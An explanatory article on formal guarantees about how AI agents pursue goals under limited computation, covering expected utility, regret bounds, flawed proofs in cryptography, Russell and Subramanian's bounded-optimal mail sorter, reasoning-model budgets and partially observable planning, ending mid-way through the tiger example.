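# Formal guarantees on how AI agents pursue goals when computation is limited

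## Guarantees about what an agent tries to do and about what happens

In computer science and economics, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. Chess engines and programs that route delivery vans are both agents. Researchers try to prove that an agent's choices are the best available, or within some margin of the best, or that it will never take a forbidden action. Unlike testing, a proof covers every case its assumptions allow, including cases nobody thought to try. But real machines have limited time and memory, so they may be unable to find the best choice even when it is easy to define. A proof about choices also relies on a mathematical description of the world, which may be inaccurate.

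A *guarantee about pursuit* concerns the agent's choices, or their expected results under a stated model. A *guarantee about outcomes* is that an event in the world will happen, won't happen, or has at most a given probability. Most of the theorems in this field concern pursuit, although readers may naturally take "provably safe" as a promise about outcomes.

### One choice between two roads

Suppose a program decides each morning how a van will carry blood samples from a village clinic to a hospital. Its code is the *agent program*. The *environment* is everything that receives the program's decisions and sends back observations, which here means the van, the roads, the weather and the hospital. A *utility function* assigns a number to each course of events according to how well it meets the goal. Here it assigns 100 if the samples arrive by noon, 80 if they arrive in the afternoon, and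 0 if they spoil on the way. Often the program receives a score at each step, called a *reward*, and the utility is the sum of the rewards.

The program has two actions. The mountain pass gets the van there by noon, except that on one day in ten snow traps it and the samples spoil. The valley road always takes until the afternoon. The *value* of each choice is its expected utility, every possible score weighted by its probability:

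- Pass: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90
- Valley: 1 × 80 = 80

The arithmetic above proves that a program that picks the pass is optimal. It still loses the samples on one morning in ten. Over ten trips, if each day's weather is independent, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. These losses don't refute the theorem, which was about an average. A program that always picks the valley road has a worse guarantee about pursuit but a better one about outcomes, because in this model it never loses a sample.

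A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every history of observations, whether or not any machine can compute it in time. Suppose the program receives a forecast, snow or no snow, before each trip. Over ten trips it could meet 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 different histories of forecasts. With two possible actions for each history, there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies, a number with 616 digits. One of them has the highest value, and a short program may well match it, such as "take the valley when the forecast is snow". But a machine needs a program to run, and the definition of the best policy doesn't provide one.

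### The forms a guarantee can take

Let V(π) be the value of a policy π, and let V* be the highest value that any policy attains. *Exact optimality* means V(π) = V*. Proving it requires either knowing the utility function and the probabilities or averaging over a weighted list of candidate environments. The guarantee then holds from the first action. A variation called bounded optimality requires a program only to match the best program that the same machine can run.

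*Epsilon-optimality* allows a shortfall of up to ε, so V(π) ≥ V* − ε. The valley road has a value of 80 and the optimum is 90, so the valley road is 10-optimal. The theorist needs the same knowledge as before, but the program can need much less computation, and the theorem often gives the number of steps after which the program is within the margin. Whether the margin is small depends on the scale of the utilities. Multiplying them all by a thousand would make the same valley road 10,000-optimal.

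Suppose nobody knows how often snow closes the pass, so the program has to learn it by driving. *Regret* is the reward that the best policy would have collected minus what the learner collected. Always taking the valley road adds an average of 10 to regret per trip, or 1,000 after a hundred trips. A regret bound typically has a form like 50√T after T trips, which is at most 500 after a hundred trips (5 per trip) and at most 5,000 after ten thousand (0.5 per trip). Before trip 25, this bound guarantees no better result than always taking the valley road. The proof assumes only that the true environment belongs to some class, here the environments in which the pass closes each day with the same unknown probability. A bound stated in terms of T holds after any number of trips. The weaker statement that regret per trip tends to zero is *asymptotic*, meaning that it doesn't specify how many trips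 this will take. A learner that takes the valley road for its first billion years and only then starts to learn would satisfy it.

Some theorems show *superiority to a named class of rivals*, sometimes minus a penalty, instead of comparing the agent with the best policy. The proof may need no knowledge of the environment beyond what the rivals have, and the guarantee may hold at each step or only in the limit. How useful the guarantee is depends on the rivals. If every rival always drives through the valley, matching them means a value of 80.

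*Conformity to a specification* means that a system obeys a formal statement of what it must or must not do, such as "never enter the pass after a closure notice". It involves no utilities. Proving that an agent conforms requires a model of which events can follow which, but not always of how likely they are. A "never" rule applies from the first step, while an "eventually" rule has no deadline unless the specification includes one. A van that stays in the garage conforms to the rule about the pass, so a proof of conformity may not show that the agent is useful. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes a softer version, in which a system meets its specification with a probability that the designers can guarantee. The difficulty of achieving certainty is a theme of *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting under the US National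 Science Foundation: testing gives no formal guarantee, formal verification gives one but scales badly, and statistical methods give only probabilistic ones.

### Between the choice and the result

In the van example, chance created a gap between what the program pursued and what happened. A wrong world model can also create one. If snow actually closes the pass on three days in ten, the pass is worth 70 and the valley road is better, as it is whenever the probability of closure exceeds 0.2. The proof of optimality is still valid, but only for the program's inaccurate model of the road. This is why some current proposals, such as *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), pair proofs with explicit scientific models of the world. A wrong goal can create the same kind of gap. If a lost sample can lead to a patient's death and should count as −200 rather than 0, the pass is worth 0.9 × 100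 − 0.1 × 200 = 70, and the program has optimised the wrong goal even though its arithmetic is correct.

Cryptography has a longer record of such failures, because attackers have a motive to look for them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, collected several cases in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). The first is the encryption system that Michael Rabin published in 1979, which squares the message and keeps the remainder after division by n, a product of two secret primes. Rabin proved that anyone able to undo this could also factor n. For example, when n = 77, squaring 10 leaves a remainder of 23. Squaring 45 also leaves 23, so the remainder doesn't determine which number the sender squared. If the sender squared 10 and a decryption method returns 45, the difference,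 45 − 10 = 35, shares the factor 7 with 77, which reveals one of the secret primes. With a random starting number, this works about half the time.

So breaking the system is as hard as factoring. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so "provably secure" always meant "secure if factoring is hard". Ron Rivest then noticed a more serious problem, which is that an attacker might trick the user into decrypting a number the attacker chose. The attacker can then carry out the procedure in Rabin's proof, using the user's machine as the decryption method. The theorem was correct, but it only covered attackers who can't get the user to decrypt anything for them.

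Physical machines also differ from their formal descriptions. A computer draws power and gives off radiation while it encrypts, and MIRI notes that statistical analysis of either can be enough to break a system whose proof doesn't cover them. Attackers who used the Spectre and Meltdown flaws read secrets from the timing of a processor's memory caches, which the usual specifications left out. The Computing Research Association's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) recommends putting time into the specification and proving software and hardware together. That narrows the gap, but someone still has to check that the physical chip matches the design. When the firm Computational Logic had its formally specified FM9001 processor fabricated, its engineers relied on testing for this check, and the chips passed.

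The proof itself can also contain an undetected error. MIRI's example is a digital signature scheme that Boldyreva and colleagues published in 2007 with a security proof, and that others soon broke. MIRI mistakenly names the scheme as OMS (ordered multisignatures). The 2007 paper contained two schemes, and Hwang, Lee and Yung broke the other one, IBSAS, in *Universal Forgery of the Identity-Based Sequential Aggregate Signature Scheme* (2009). The mix-up probably came from the survey literature, since Koblitz and Menezes (2010) corrected the same confusion in a paper of their own. The example still holds, because Hwang and colleagues showed that anyone could forge a signature on any message. They also solved, in constant time, the computational problem that the security proof had assumed was hard. The error was in the 2007 paper's argument that this problem was hard, in the four-page proof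 of Theorem 5.1.

There is little data on how often published proofs are wrong. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport went through 51 reviews by one unusually careful reviewer of mathematics papers and judged that a third of the papers had a serious error. In talks, he had presented this as a third of published papers containing incorrect theorems, which he corrected in *Errors in Proofs* (2019) to incorrect proofs *or* theorems. The difference matters because *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay that gathers anecdotes on the subject, finds that a flawed proof usually turns out to have a true conclusion. This makes flawed proofs less worrying in pure mathematics, but it didn't help users of IBSAS, where the conclusion was also false.

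MIRI concludes that proofs raise confidence but never make it complete. Its position is that an advanced AI system might work if there is a proof and definitely won't work without one. The cryptographic cases support the first claim well, but the post doesn't really argue for the second. Self-Aware Systems' *we can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013) is more optimistic and calls proof the best current technique for guaranteeing safety. That is defensible if safety means conforming to a specification, but much less so if it means that nothing bad happens.

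A footnote in the MIRI post applies the distinction between pursuit and outcome to a well-known case. Critics often accused Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, of promising "provably friendly" AI, meaning AI that is certain to be good for people. MIRI suggests that if he ever used the phrase, he probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, not about its behaviour in the physical world. A proof about structure might show that a system rewrites its own code correctly. In 2014 MIRI added several passages that a reader had found. In one from 2008, Yudkowsky does write "provably correct Friendly AI", without explaining it. The clearest passage, a mailing-list comment from September 2005, concerns the reliability of long proofs.

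### What a machine can compute, remember and prove

A function is *computable* if some program always stops and gives the correct value for every input. Many well-defined functions are not computable. For example, no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever halt. But a program can start with the answer "it never halts", run the program in question, and change the answer to "it halts" if that program stops. The answer changes at most once and is eventually right in every case, which makes the halting problem *limit computable*. However, while the answer is still "it never halts", there is no general way to tell whether it will change.

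Most practical problems are computable, but the time and memory they require grow with the size n of the input. Theorists call a method feasible if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n². For n = 100, a machine doing a billion steps a second finishes n² steps in ten microseconds and 2ⁿ steps in about forty trillion years. Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, concedes that this criterion is crude, since it counts n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps as feasible, but finds that it matches practice surprisingly often. P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be *checked* in polynomial time, as with a Sudoku. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. *PSPACE* is the class of problems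 solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes, such as playing Hex optimally on boards of growing size. Nearly all specialists believe that P is smaller than NP and NP smaller than PSPACE, but nobody has proved either. These classes describe the worst case as inputs grow, so a particular instance of an NP-hard problem may be easy.

Memory is counted separately from time because a machine can reuse it. A machine with B bits of memory can run for up to 2ᴮ steps before it must halt or repeat itself. Williams (2025) showed in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* that any computation taking t steps on a multitape Turing machine, a standard theoretical computer, can be done with only about √(t log t) memory. The previous bound, t/log t, had stood for fifty years. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the new bound is about six million memory cells, down from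 twenty-five billion. The theorem reduces memory but doesn't guarantee speed. A machine can also use more memory to save time. Aaronson describes a table that lists every possible conversation history of up to 10²⁰ bits, with the next thing to say beside each. The table is a policy in its simplest form, and it is computable because it is finite, but it would not fit in the observable universe.

A *formal proof* is a finite list of statements, each an axiom or a consequence of earlier ones by a fixed rule. Checking a proof takes time polynomial in its length, but finding one may take much longer. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel asked how fast a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. Trying every string takes about 2ⁿ steps, which is infeasible at n = 1,000, and the problem is as hard as any in NP. Some true statements have no proof of any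 length in a given system. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) extends this limit to safety verification, where individual cases can contain more information than the formal system can handle, and extra computing power doesn't help.

Yudkowsky's 2005 comment starts from the difference between finding a proof and checking one. No known algorithm could prove a processor design correct unaided in the age of the universe, he wrote, but people can choose the lemmas (intermediate results) and have a machine verify the steps. If the axioms are consistent, a machine-checked proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, because the steps have no independent ways to fail. If a human reader checked the proof instead and missed an error in one step out of a thousand, ten steps would all be sound with probability 99%, and ten thousand with probability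 0.005%.

A consistent set of axioms can still prove false statements, but not false statements of the form "no run of this program ever reaches state X", provided the system includes basic arithmetic. If some run did reach X, the system could prove that too, by replaying the run, and so would be inconsistent. The checker is a weaker point, because it is also a program. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (2015) reports a proof that the core of the Milawa theorem prover, running on 8,200 lines of verified machine code, proves only true statements. This leaves much less room for doubt, but the result still relies on HOL4, the second theorem prover that checked the proof, and on 200 lines of unverified C.

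These measures apply to three tasks: designing an agent, which means finding its program; running it, which means computing each action; and proving something about it, which means finding a proof. One of these can be easy while another is hard. Aaronson mentions Gil Kalai's suggestion that an efficient program for human conversation might exist even if finding it took exponential resources. A trained neural network can answer in a second, yet people may fail for years to prove a property of it. Verified software has so far been rare because proofs are hard to produce. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that few engineers could use the verification tools and that the labour was extreme. It expects AI systems that write code to make verification easier, perhaps enough to verify much of the infrastructure on which AI agents run. Easier proofs would not reduce the computation needed to design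 or run an agent.

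## A mail sorter with the best program for its machine

A mail-sorting machine has to read the zip code on each letter and send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. A program that never misreads a zip code is useless if it needs a minute per letter. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian used this machine to argue that AI theory should aim for the best program a given machine can run. Theorists had instead defined the ideal agent as one that always picks the best action, which no real machine can do in time. For some simple machines, Russell and Subramanian proved which program was best.

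### Four standards for a rational agent

*Perfect rationality* means taking, at every instant, the action with the highest expected utility given what the agent has observed. No such agent exists outside trivial environments, because computing the action takes time. *Calculative rationality* means eventually returning the action that was best when the agent started thinking. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end has this property, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. *Metalevel rationality* means finding the best combination of computation and action for each decision, counting the time the computation takes. *Bounded optimality*, which Russell and Subramanian favoured, applies to whole programs instead of single decisions.

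The economist Herbert Simon had already objected that real people and firms have little time to deliberate. In 1955 he described decision-makers who *satisfice*, stopping at the first option that reaches a preset "aspiration level". With an aspiration level of 75, the dispatcher of the blood samples would settle for the valley road, worth 80, without considering the pass, worth 90. Satisficing describes many human decisions well, but it is a loose standard for designing agents. Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, objects that it gives a designer no way to tell which of two rules of thumb is better, or what to do when one agent has many different tasks.

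The statistician I. J. Good proposed a stricter standard in 1971. His "type II rationality" maximises expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating, which makes it the same as the metalevel standard. It requires *metareasoning*, or reasoning about which computations to do. Metareasoning works well with an *anytime algorithm*, which always has an answer ready and improves it as time passes. For example, a chess program can search two moves deep, then three, then four, and use a simple rule to stop when another level isn't worth the time.

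Eric Horvitz's *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) applied this to medicine. A program has to estimate the probability that a patient in intensive care has some condition, using one of two methods. One quickly gives a rough answer, while the other is worse at first but becomes more precise. If the value of an answer shrinks with delay, there is a best time to stop each method. The slower method is better under moderate time pressure, but the quicker one is better once the patient is dangerously short of oxygen. Horvitz used the term "bounded optimality" for choosing the available method, or sequence of methods, with the highest value after subtracting the value lost to delay.

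But choosing a method also takes time. A chess program with three minutes for a move could spend some of that time deciding which lines to search. It should then decide how long to spend on that decision, and so on. Das recounts how the economist John Conlisk set out this regress formally. The agent replaces a problem P with F(P), the same problem with deliberation costs included, but F(P) also takes deliberation to solve, which calls for F(F(P)). Researchers nearly always stop at the first level and hope that it is good enough. Horvitz conceded in a footnote that some limit on the effort spent choosing a method would have to come from experience or a rule of thumb.

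Russell and Subramanian end the regress by comparing whole programs. A program may do no metareasoning, one level of it, or five, and its value already reflects the time this takes. The designer compares the programs before the agent runs, so the comparison uses none of the agent's time.

### What a machine can do on time

Every program on a machine M carries out some policy, if "do nothing" counts as its action while it is still computing. Russell and Subramanian call a policy *feasible* for M if some program on M carries it out:

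Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that M can run }

Agent(l, M) is the policy that program l produces on machine M. A policy can be computable without being feasible, because the machine must also produce each action at the right moment. The exhaustive chess program can compute the best move in every position, but it takes too long to do so under tournament rules, so the policy it carries out is to make no move until it loses on time.

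Let V(l, M, **E**) be the expected utility of running l on M, averaged over a set **E** of environments with given probabilities. The bounded-optimal program is then

l_opt = the program l, among all that M can run, with the highest V(l, M, **E**)

A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has 2²⁶ bits, so it can hold any one of 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of them don't play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected result in tournament play, because any finite set of programs has a best member. Finding it is hard, and Russell and Subramanian said they could not yet identify the best chess program.

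### Three rules and an uncertain deadline

They turned to machines that run *decision rules* one after another. Each rule takes a known time and recommends an action of known average quality. At the deadline, the machine gets a signal and acts on the best recommendation so far. In one example, three rules have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds respectively. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds.

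Running all three in order, the machine finishes the first rule after 2 seconds, the second after 7 and the third after 14, which is always too late. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds with probability 0.5, and after 7 seconds with probability 0.3. The single rules are easier to work out:

| Program | Finishing times in seconds | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First rule alone | 2 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
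| Second rule alone | 5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Third rule alone | 7 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| All three in order | 2, 7, 14 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

So the sequence does no better than the second rule alone, because each rule's quality is exactly a tenth of its running time. Running the first rule before the second gains 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, because the machine has something to act on between 2 and 7 seconds. But it also delays the second rule's result from 5 seconds to 7, which loses 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Sequences help when the first seconds of computation add the most quality. If the first rule had a quality of 0.3 instead, for example, running it before the second would be worth 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30, while no single rule would be worth more than 0.25.

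Russell and Subramanian proved which program is best under three kinds of time pressure. With a *fixed deadline*, the best program is the single highest-quality rule that finishes in time, which is the second rule if the deadline is 6 seconds. With a *fixed cost per second*, it is the single rule with the highest quality after subtracting the cost. At 0.05 per second, that is the third rule, worth 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35. With a *random deadline*, the best program may be a sequence of rules, and the designer has to search for it.

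The search can skip any sequence in which a worse rule follows a better one, because the machine would ignore the worse rule's recommendation, and deleting that rule lets later rules finish sooner. This leaves 2ⁿ possible sequences drawn from n rules. Adding a better rule to the end of a sequence never makes it worse, so some optimal sequence ends with the best rule, and the search can be limited to sequences that end with it.

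The remaining search uses dynamic programming, which builds the solution from a table of smaller solutions. Number the rules from worst to best, let tᵢ and qᵢ be the time and quality of rule i, and let P(t) be the probability that the deadline has arrived by time t. The table entry S(i, t) is the highest value of any sequence that ends with rule i at time t:

S(i, t) = the maximum, over rules k worse than i, of S(k, t − tᵢ) + (qᵢ − qₖ)(1 − P(t))

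The last term is the improvement in quality multiplied by the chance that the machine is still running when the rule finishes. Rule 0 stands for having run no rules yet, and its quality is 0. In the example, the first rule finishes at 2 seconds and gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The second finishes at 7 seconds and raises the total to 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.25, and the third adds nothing.

The method takes time proportional to n²L, where L is the total running time of all the rules. For 40 rules taking from 1 to 40 seconds, n²L is about 1.3 million, while there are 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, ordered sequences to try one by one. The method isn't strictly polynomial-time, because measuring in tenths of a second makes L ten times larger but barely lengthens the description of the problem. Rounding the numbers gives a polynomial-time method that comes as close to the optimum as the designer likes. For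 some deadline distributions, including the exponential, an exact method takes time proportional to n². Russell and Subramanian could not prove that the general problem is hard.

### The simulated sorter

The model is based on a real sorting machine that ran a single neural network on a chip. In the simulation, a network that runs for t seconds reads the zip code correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59% after one second, 93% after three and 99% after five. A correct reading scores 1 and a misreading 0. The program can also send a letter to a reject bin immediately, for a score between 0 and 1. Letters arrive at random intervals, and the designer can choose from 40 networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds.

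Russell and Subramanian compared four programs: the bounded-optimal sequence, the best single network, the network whose running time equals the average interval between letters, and the network that finishes in time for 90% of letters. The sequence and the best single network both did best at about 6 letters a minute, where the sequence was about 7% better. The 90% network did badly when letters came three seconds apart or less but caught up with the best single network at slower rates. The network timed to the average interval did well only at the fastest rates. When the intervals varied more around a fixed average of 20 seconds, the sequence was hardly affected, and its lead over the best single network grew.

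The paper calls the 7% a gain without extra computational resources, which is true of processor time. But the chip must store several networks instead of one, and the model includes no penalty for that memory. The paper also assumes the accuracy curve rather than measuring it. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, which favours sequences.

"Best" here also means best among sequences of the 40 networks. The theorem doesn't cover other programs a real chip could run, such as one that passes a first network's partial results to a second, or one that stops early when the handwriting is clear. Russell and Subramanian left the case where rules use each other's results for later work.

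### When the designer has to learn the rules

So far the designer has known the quality of every rule. Suppose instead that a learning algorithm trains one rule for each running time and estimates its quality. Let ε be the largest gap in quality between a learned rule and the best possible rule with the same running time, and let ε_q be the largest error in the estimated qualities. The program with the highest estimated value then has a true value at most ε + 2ε_q below that of the bounded-optimal program. The estimation error counts twice because the designer may overrate the chosen program by ε_q and underrate a better one by the same amount. With ε = 0.02 and ε_q = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.04.

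The training letters may be unrepresentative, so the bound holds only with high probability. Let δ be the chance that a given rule misses the margin ε, δ_q the chance that its estimate misses ε_q, and m the number of rules in the bounded-optimal program. Russell and Subramanian say the bound holds with probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ_q), which seems slightly too high. The designer chooses from all n learned rules and could pick a badly overrated one that isn't in the optimal program. So all n estimates have to be accurate, and the safe figure is 1 − mδ − nδ_q. With 40 rules, five of them in the optimal program, and both error chances at 0.001, the guaranteed probability falls from 99% to 95.5%.

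The number of training letters required is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the rules, at least for some ways of writing rules. The letters must keep coming from the same distribution. Russell and Subramanian thought this requirement too restrictive, partly because an agent that learns can change the situations it meets later.

### One program for every kind of time pressure

Exact bounded optimality depends on small details of the hardware, so a slightly faster chip may need a different program. Computer scientists avoid a similar problem with ordinary algorithms by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian did the same for agents. A program l is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there is a constant k such that l, on a machine k times faster, does at least as well as any other program on the original machine. The worst-case version compares each program's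 lowest value among environments of equal complexity, and l has to meet this standard only above some level of complexity. "Asymptotic" therefore refers to growing complexity, not unlimited time.

The definition gives l a machine k times faster, rather than k times longer on the same machine. The two are equivalent for ordinary algorithms, but an agent decides for itself when to stop, and by then the letter may have jammed the sorter. As the authors acknowledge, the definition guarantees little if k is enormous.

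The looser standard allows a *universal* program, which is asymptotically bounded-optimal whatever the time pressure. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. With the three rules above, it runs nothing for the 1-second deadline, the first rule for the 2-second deadline and again for the 4-second deadline, and the third rule for the 8-second deadline.

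The doubling explains why the machine has to be four times faster. Suppose the deadline falls just after 4 seconds. The program for 8 seconds is at least as good as any program that could finish by the deadline. On the original machine, the programs for 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds take at most 15 seconds in total, slightly less than four times the deadline, so a machine four times faster finishes them all in time. Rounding the deadline up to the next power of two can double the time needed, and running the shorter programs first can nearly double it again. If the programs in the sequence are only asymptotically bounded-optimal, the required speedup is four times their own constant factor.

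In the example with a random deadline of up to 10 seconds, the faster machine finishes the first rule after half a second and the third after 2.75 seconds. Its value is about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine. Most of this gain comes from the hardware, because the third rule alone would have a value of about 0.58 on the faster machine. Not knowing the deadline in advance lowers the value by only about 4% here.

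The universal program still needs a rule for when to act. If a signal announces the deadline, the program stops then. If instead each second of delay lowers the value of the result, the designer has to specify a quality at which to stop, as with Simon's aspiration level. Universal search, one of the ingredients of the Gödel machine, also runs candidates in turn, with a constant-factor slowdown.

### Finding a good program and proving that it is best

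Bounded optimality assumes that the designer knows which situations the agent will face and how often. Das accepts bounded optimality as the right goal but doubts that anyone can usually prove an agent has reached it. In one of his examples, an agent called Mary makes 100 predictions, each a 0 or a 1, and scores a point for each correct one. Full Bayesian updating is too slow for her. Many standard learning methods would fit within her limits, but none is clearly the best across different kinds of data. Her designer may also be wrong about what kind of data she will see.

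An agent that holds conversations, orders food and books flights is even harder to prove optimal, because these tasks share its memory and time. The best program overall may not be the best at any single task, so a designer can't find it by proving which program is best for each task separately. Das concludes that designers should usually give up on proof, use the best program anyone has found, and test it in realistic conditions. This is sensible engineering, but it doesn't guarantee that no better program exists.

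Proving that a solution is the best is often much harder than finding a good one. Anyone can check that a list of moves solves a sliding-tile puzzle by making the moves, but proving that it is the shortest solution means ruling out every shorter list. Othar Hansson and Andrew Mayer, in *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, noted that standard search algorithms took exponential time largely because they guaranteed the shortest path, while most users would have been happy with a slightly longer path found sooner.

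Hansson and Mayer also give a stronger argument, in which the time spent searching counts against the solution. To be sure that a path is the best, the agent has to examine steps that are not on it. A search that examined only the steps on the path would have found it with less work, so an agent that verifies its path is the best cannot have the best solution once search time is counted.

This compares a careful search with a lucky guess. A search that examines only one path will do badly on most other puzzles. Bounded optimality avoids the paradox because it averages over many problems and leaves the proof to the designer, who does it before the agent runs. The designer still has to find the proof, and attempts usually fail at that step except in simple cases like the mail sorter's.

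### Reasoning models on a budget

The question of when to stop thinking has returned with *reasoning models*, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each step uses computation, usually measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) found that extra tokens help less and less, and that longer reasoning is associated with abandoning answers that were already correct. This cannot happen in the mail sorter, because its program has the average accuracy of each network and keeps the best recommendation so far, so the quality of the available answer never falls. A reasoning model may not be able to identify which of its answers was best.

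*MetaCtrl* (2026) treats overthinking as a failure of metareasoning and adds a controller that decides whether the model should continue, change direction or stop. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) present a method with a statistical guarantee in *Conformal Thinking*. The user sets a limit on the error rate, and the method tries to stay within it using as little computation as possible. It stops the model when the model is confident or the question looks unsolvable. This type of guarantee covers new questions only if they resemble the ones the user tuned the method on, so the problem of knowing the task distribution remains.

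Models do worse when several questions compete for the same budget. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with a shared token limit and stated points for each question. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order on the page, and the average correlation between page order and working order was 0.68. The correlation between a question's points and the effort spent on it was between 0.00 and 0.11. As the exams grew from 5 to 20 questions, the share of questions on which the five smaller open models did substantial work fell from 80% to 40%. When told to plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but didn't direct it towards questions worth more points. The other two models were previews of DeepSeek-V4, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems. The results show that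 a model can be good at solving problems and still be far from metalevel rationality.

Zhang (2026), in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, lists bounded optimality among the precursors of a related problem, in which the evidence arrives before the question. In an invented example, four blocks of a sports report arrive over a few seconds, followed by a question that must be answered within half a second. A program that waits for the question is always late. One that indexes everything in advance answers on time, using 3.25 seconds of processor time. Another guesses the question and prepares for it, using at most 2.75 seconds, and is on time when the guess is right, which is 60% of the time. The indexer is best when 3.5 seconds of processor time are available, and the guesser is best when only 2.75 are. As with the mail sorter, the best program depends on the machine, and Zhang claims only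 that it is the best on a short list.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes Simon's standard, satisficing, as a basis for deciding whether an AI agent works correctly, since such an agent generally can't compute an optimal policy and has to find a course of action that seems adequate with the resources it has. Das's 2006 objection applies to this proposal too, because someone has to decide what is adequate.

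*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) gives a construction with a proof that it finds the best routine up to a chosen length for a finite set of training tasks. Each task has a test that recognises a correct answer, so an exhaustive search through possible answers eventually solves it. The construction tries every routine within the length limit, alternating its steps with those of the exhaustive search so that each trial is certain to finish. It keeps the routine that needs the least total work, including the work of checking answers. Because the exhaustive search alone is one of the candidates, the chosen routine never needs more total work than that search on the training tasks. It may still save no work on a new task. Finding it also takes a lot of computation, since even a limit of 30 bits allows about 2.1 billion routines, and the construction has to run each of them on every training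 task.

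## Planning when the agent cannot see the whole state

The mail sorter's choice for one letter has no effect on the next. Most agents, however, make a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for later ones, and they often can't see everything that matters. A delivery robot, for example, may be unable to tell which of two identical-looking corridors it is in. Suppose the designer of such an agent knows how likely each action is to have each effect, how reliable the sensors are, and what each outcome is worth. The designer then has nothing left to learn and only needs to compute the best policy. A computer can do this quickly if the agent can see the whole situation, but if the agent can't, even a fairly good policy may be infeasible to find.

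### When the agent sees everything

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a). "Markov" means that the probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action. If the process never ends, theorists usually *discount* later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward 14 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one.

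*Value iteration* finds the best policy by working backwards. With one step left, a state is worth its best immediate reward. With t steps left, it is worth

Vₜ(s) = the maximum, over actions a, of R(s, a) + γ × the sum over s′ of T(s, a, s′) Vₜ₋₁(s′)

With 1,000 states and 10 actions, each round of value iteration takes about ten million multiplications. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give a rule for when to stop. If no state's value changed by more than ε in the last round, an agent that acts on these values loses at most 2εγ/(1 − γ) compared with the optimal policy, where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.38. The resulting policy is a table with one action per state, and the agent needs no memory to follow it.

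*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that this problem is among the hardest in P, so running many processors in parallel probably won't speed it up much. The running time is polynomial in the number of states, which can be enormous. A process with a hundred yes-or-no features has 2¹⁰⁰ states, even though a designer may be able to describe it in a few pages. For such compact descriptions, *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) proved that no polynomial-time method always comes within a fixed margin of the best value. The proof doesn't depend on any unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP, but it does use rewards too large to write out in full.

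### Two doors and a tiger

In a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state. After each action it receives an observation, whose probability depends on the action and the new state. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which an agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also give up 1 point to listen, and 85% of the time it hears the growl from the correct side. Once the agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind one of the doors at random and the game continues.

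The agent's *belief* assigns a probability to each hidden state, and the agent updates it by Bayes' rule. The belief starts at 50% for each door. After one growl from the left, the belief that the tiger is on the left is 85%. Two growls from the left have probability 0.85² = 0.7225 if the tiger is there and 0.15² = 0.0225 if it isn't, so the belief rises to 0.7225/0.745, or about 97%. If the second growl comes from the right instead, the belief returns to 50%. The current belief contains everything useful in the agent's history, so the agent doesn't need to remember the history itself.

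Opening a door at random is worth −45 on average. Listening first changes the value of opening the door opposite the growl:

- After one growl: 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5
- After two growls from the same side: 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 ≈ +6.7

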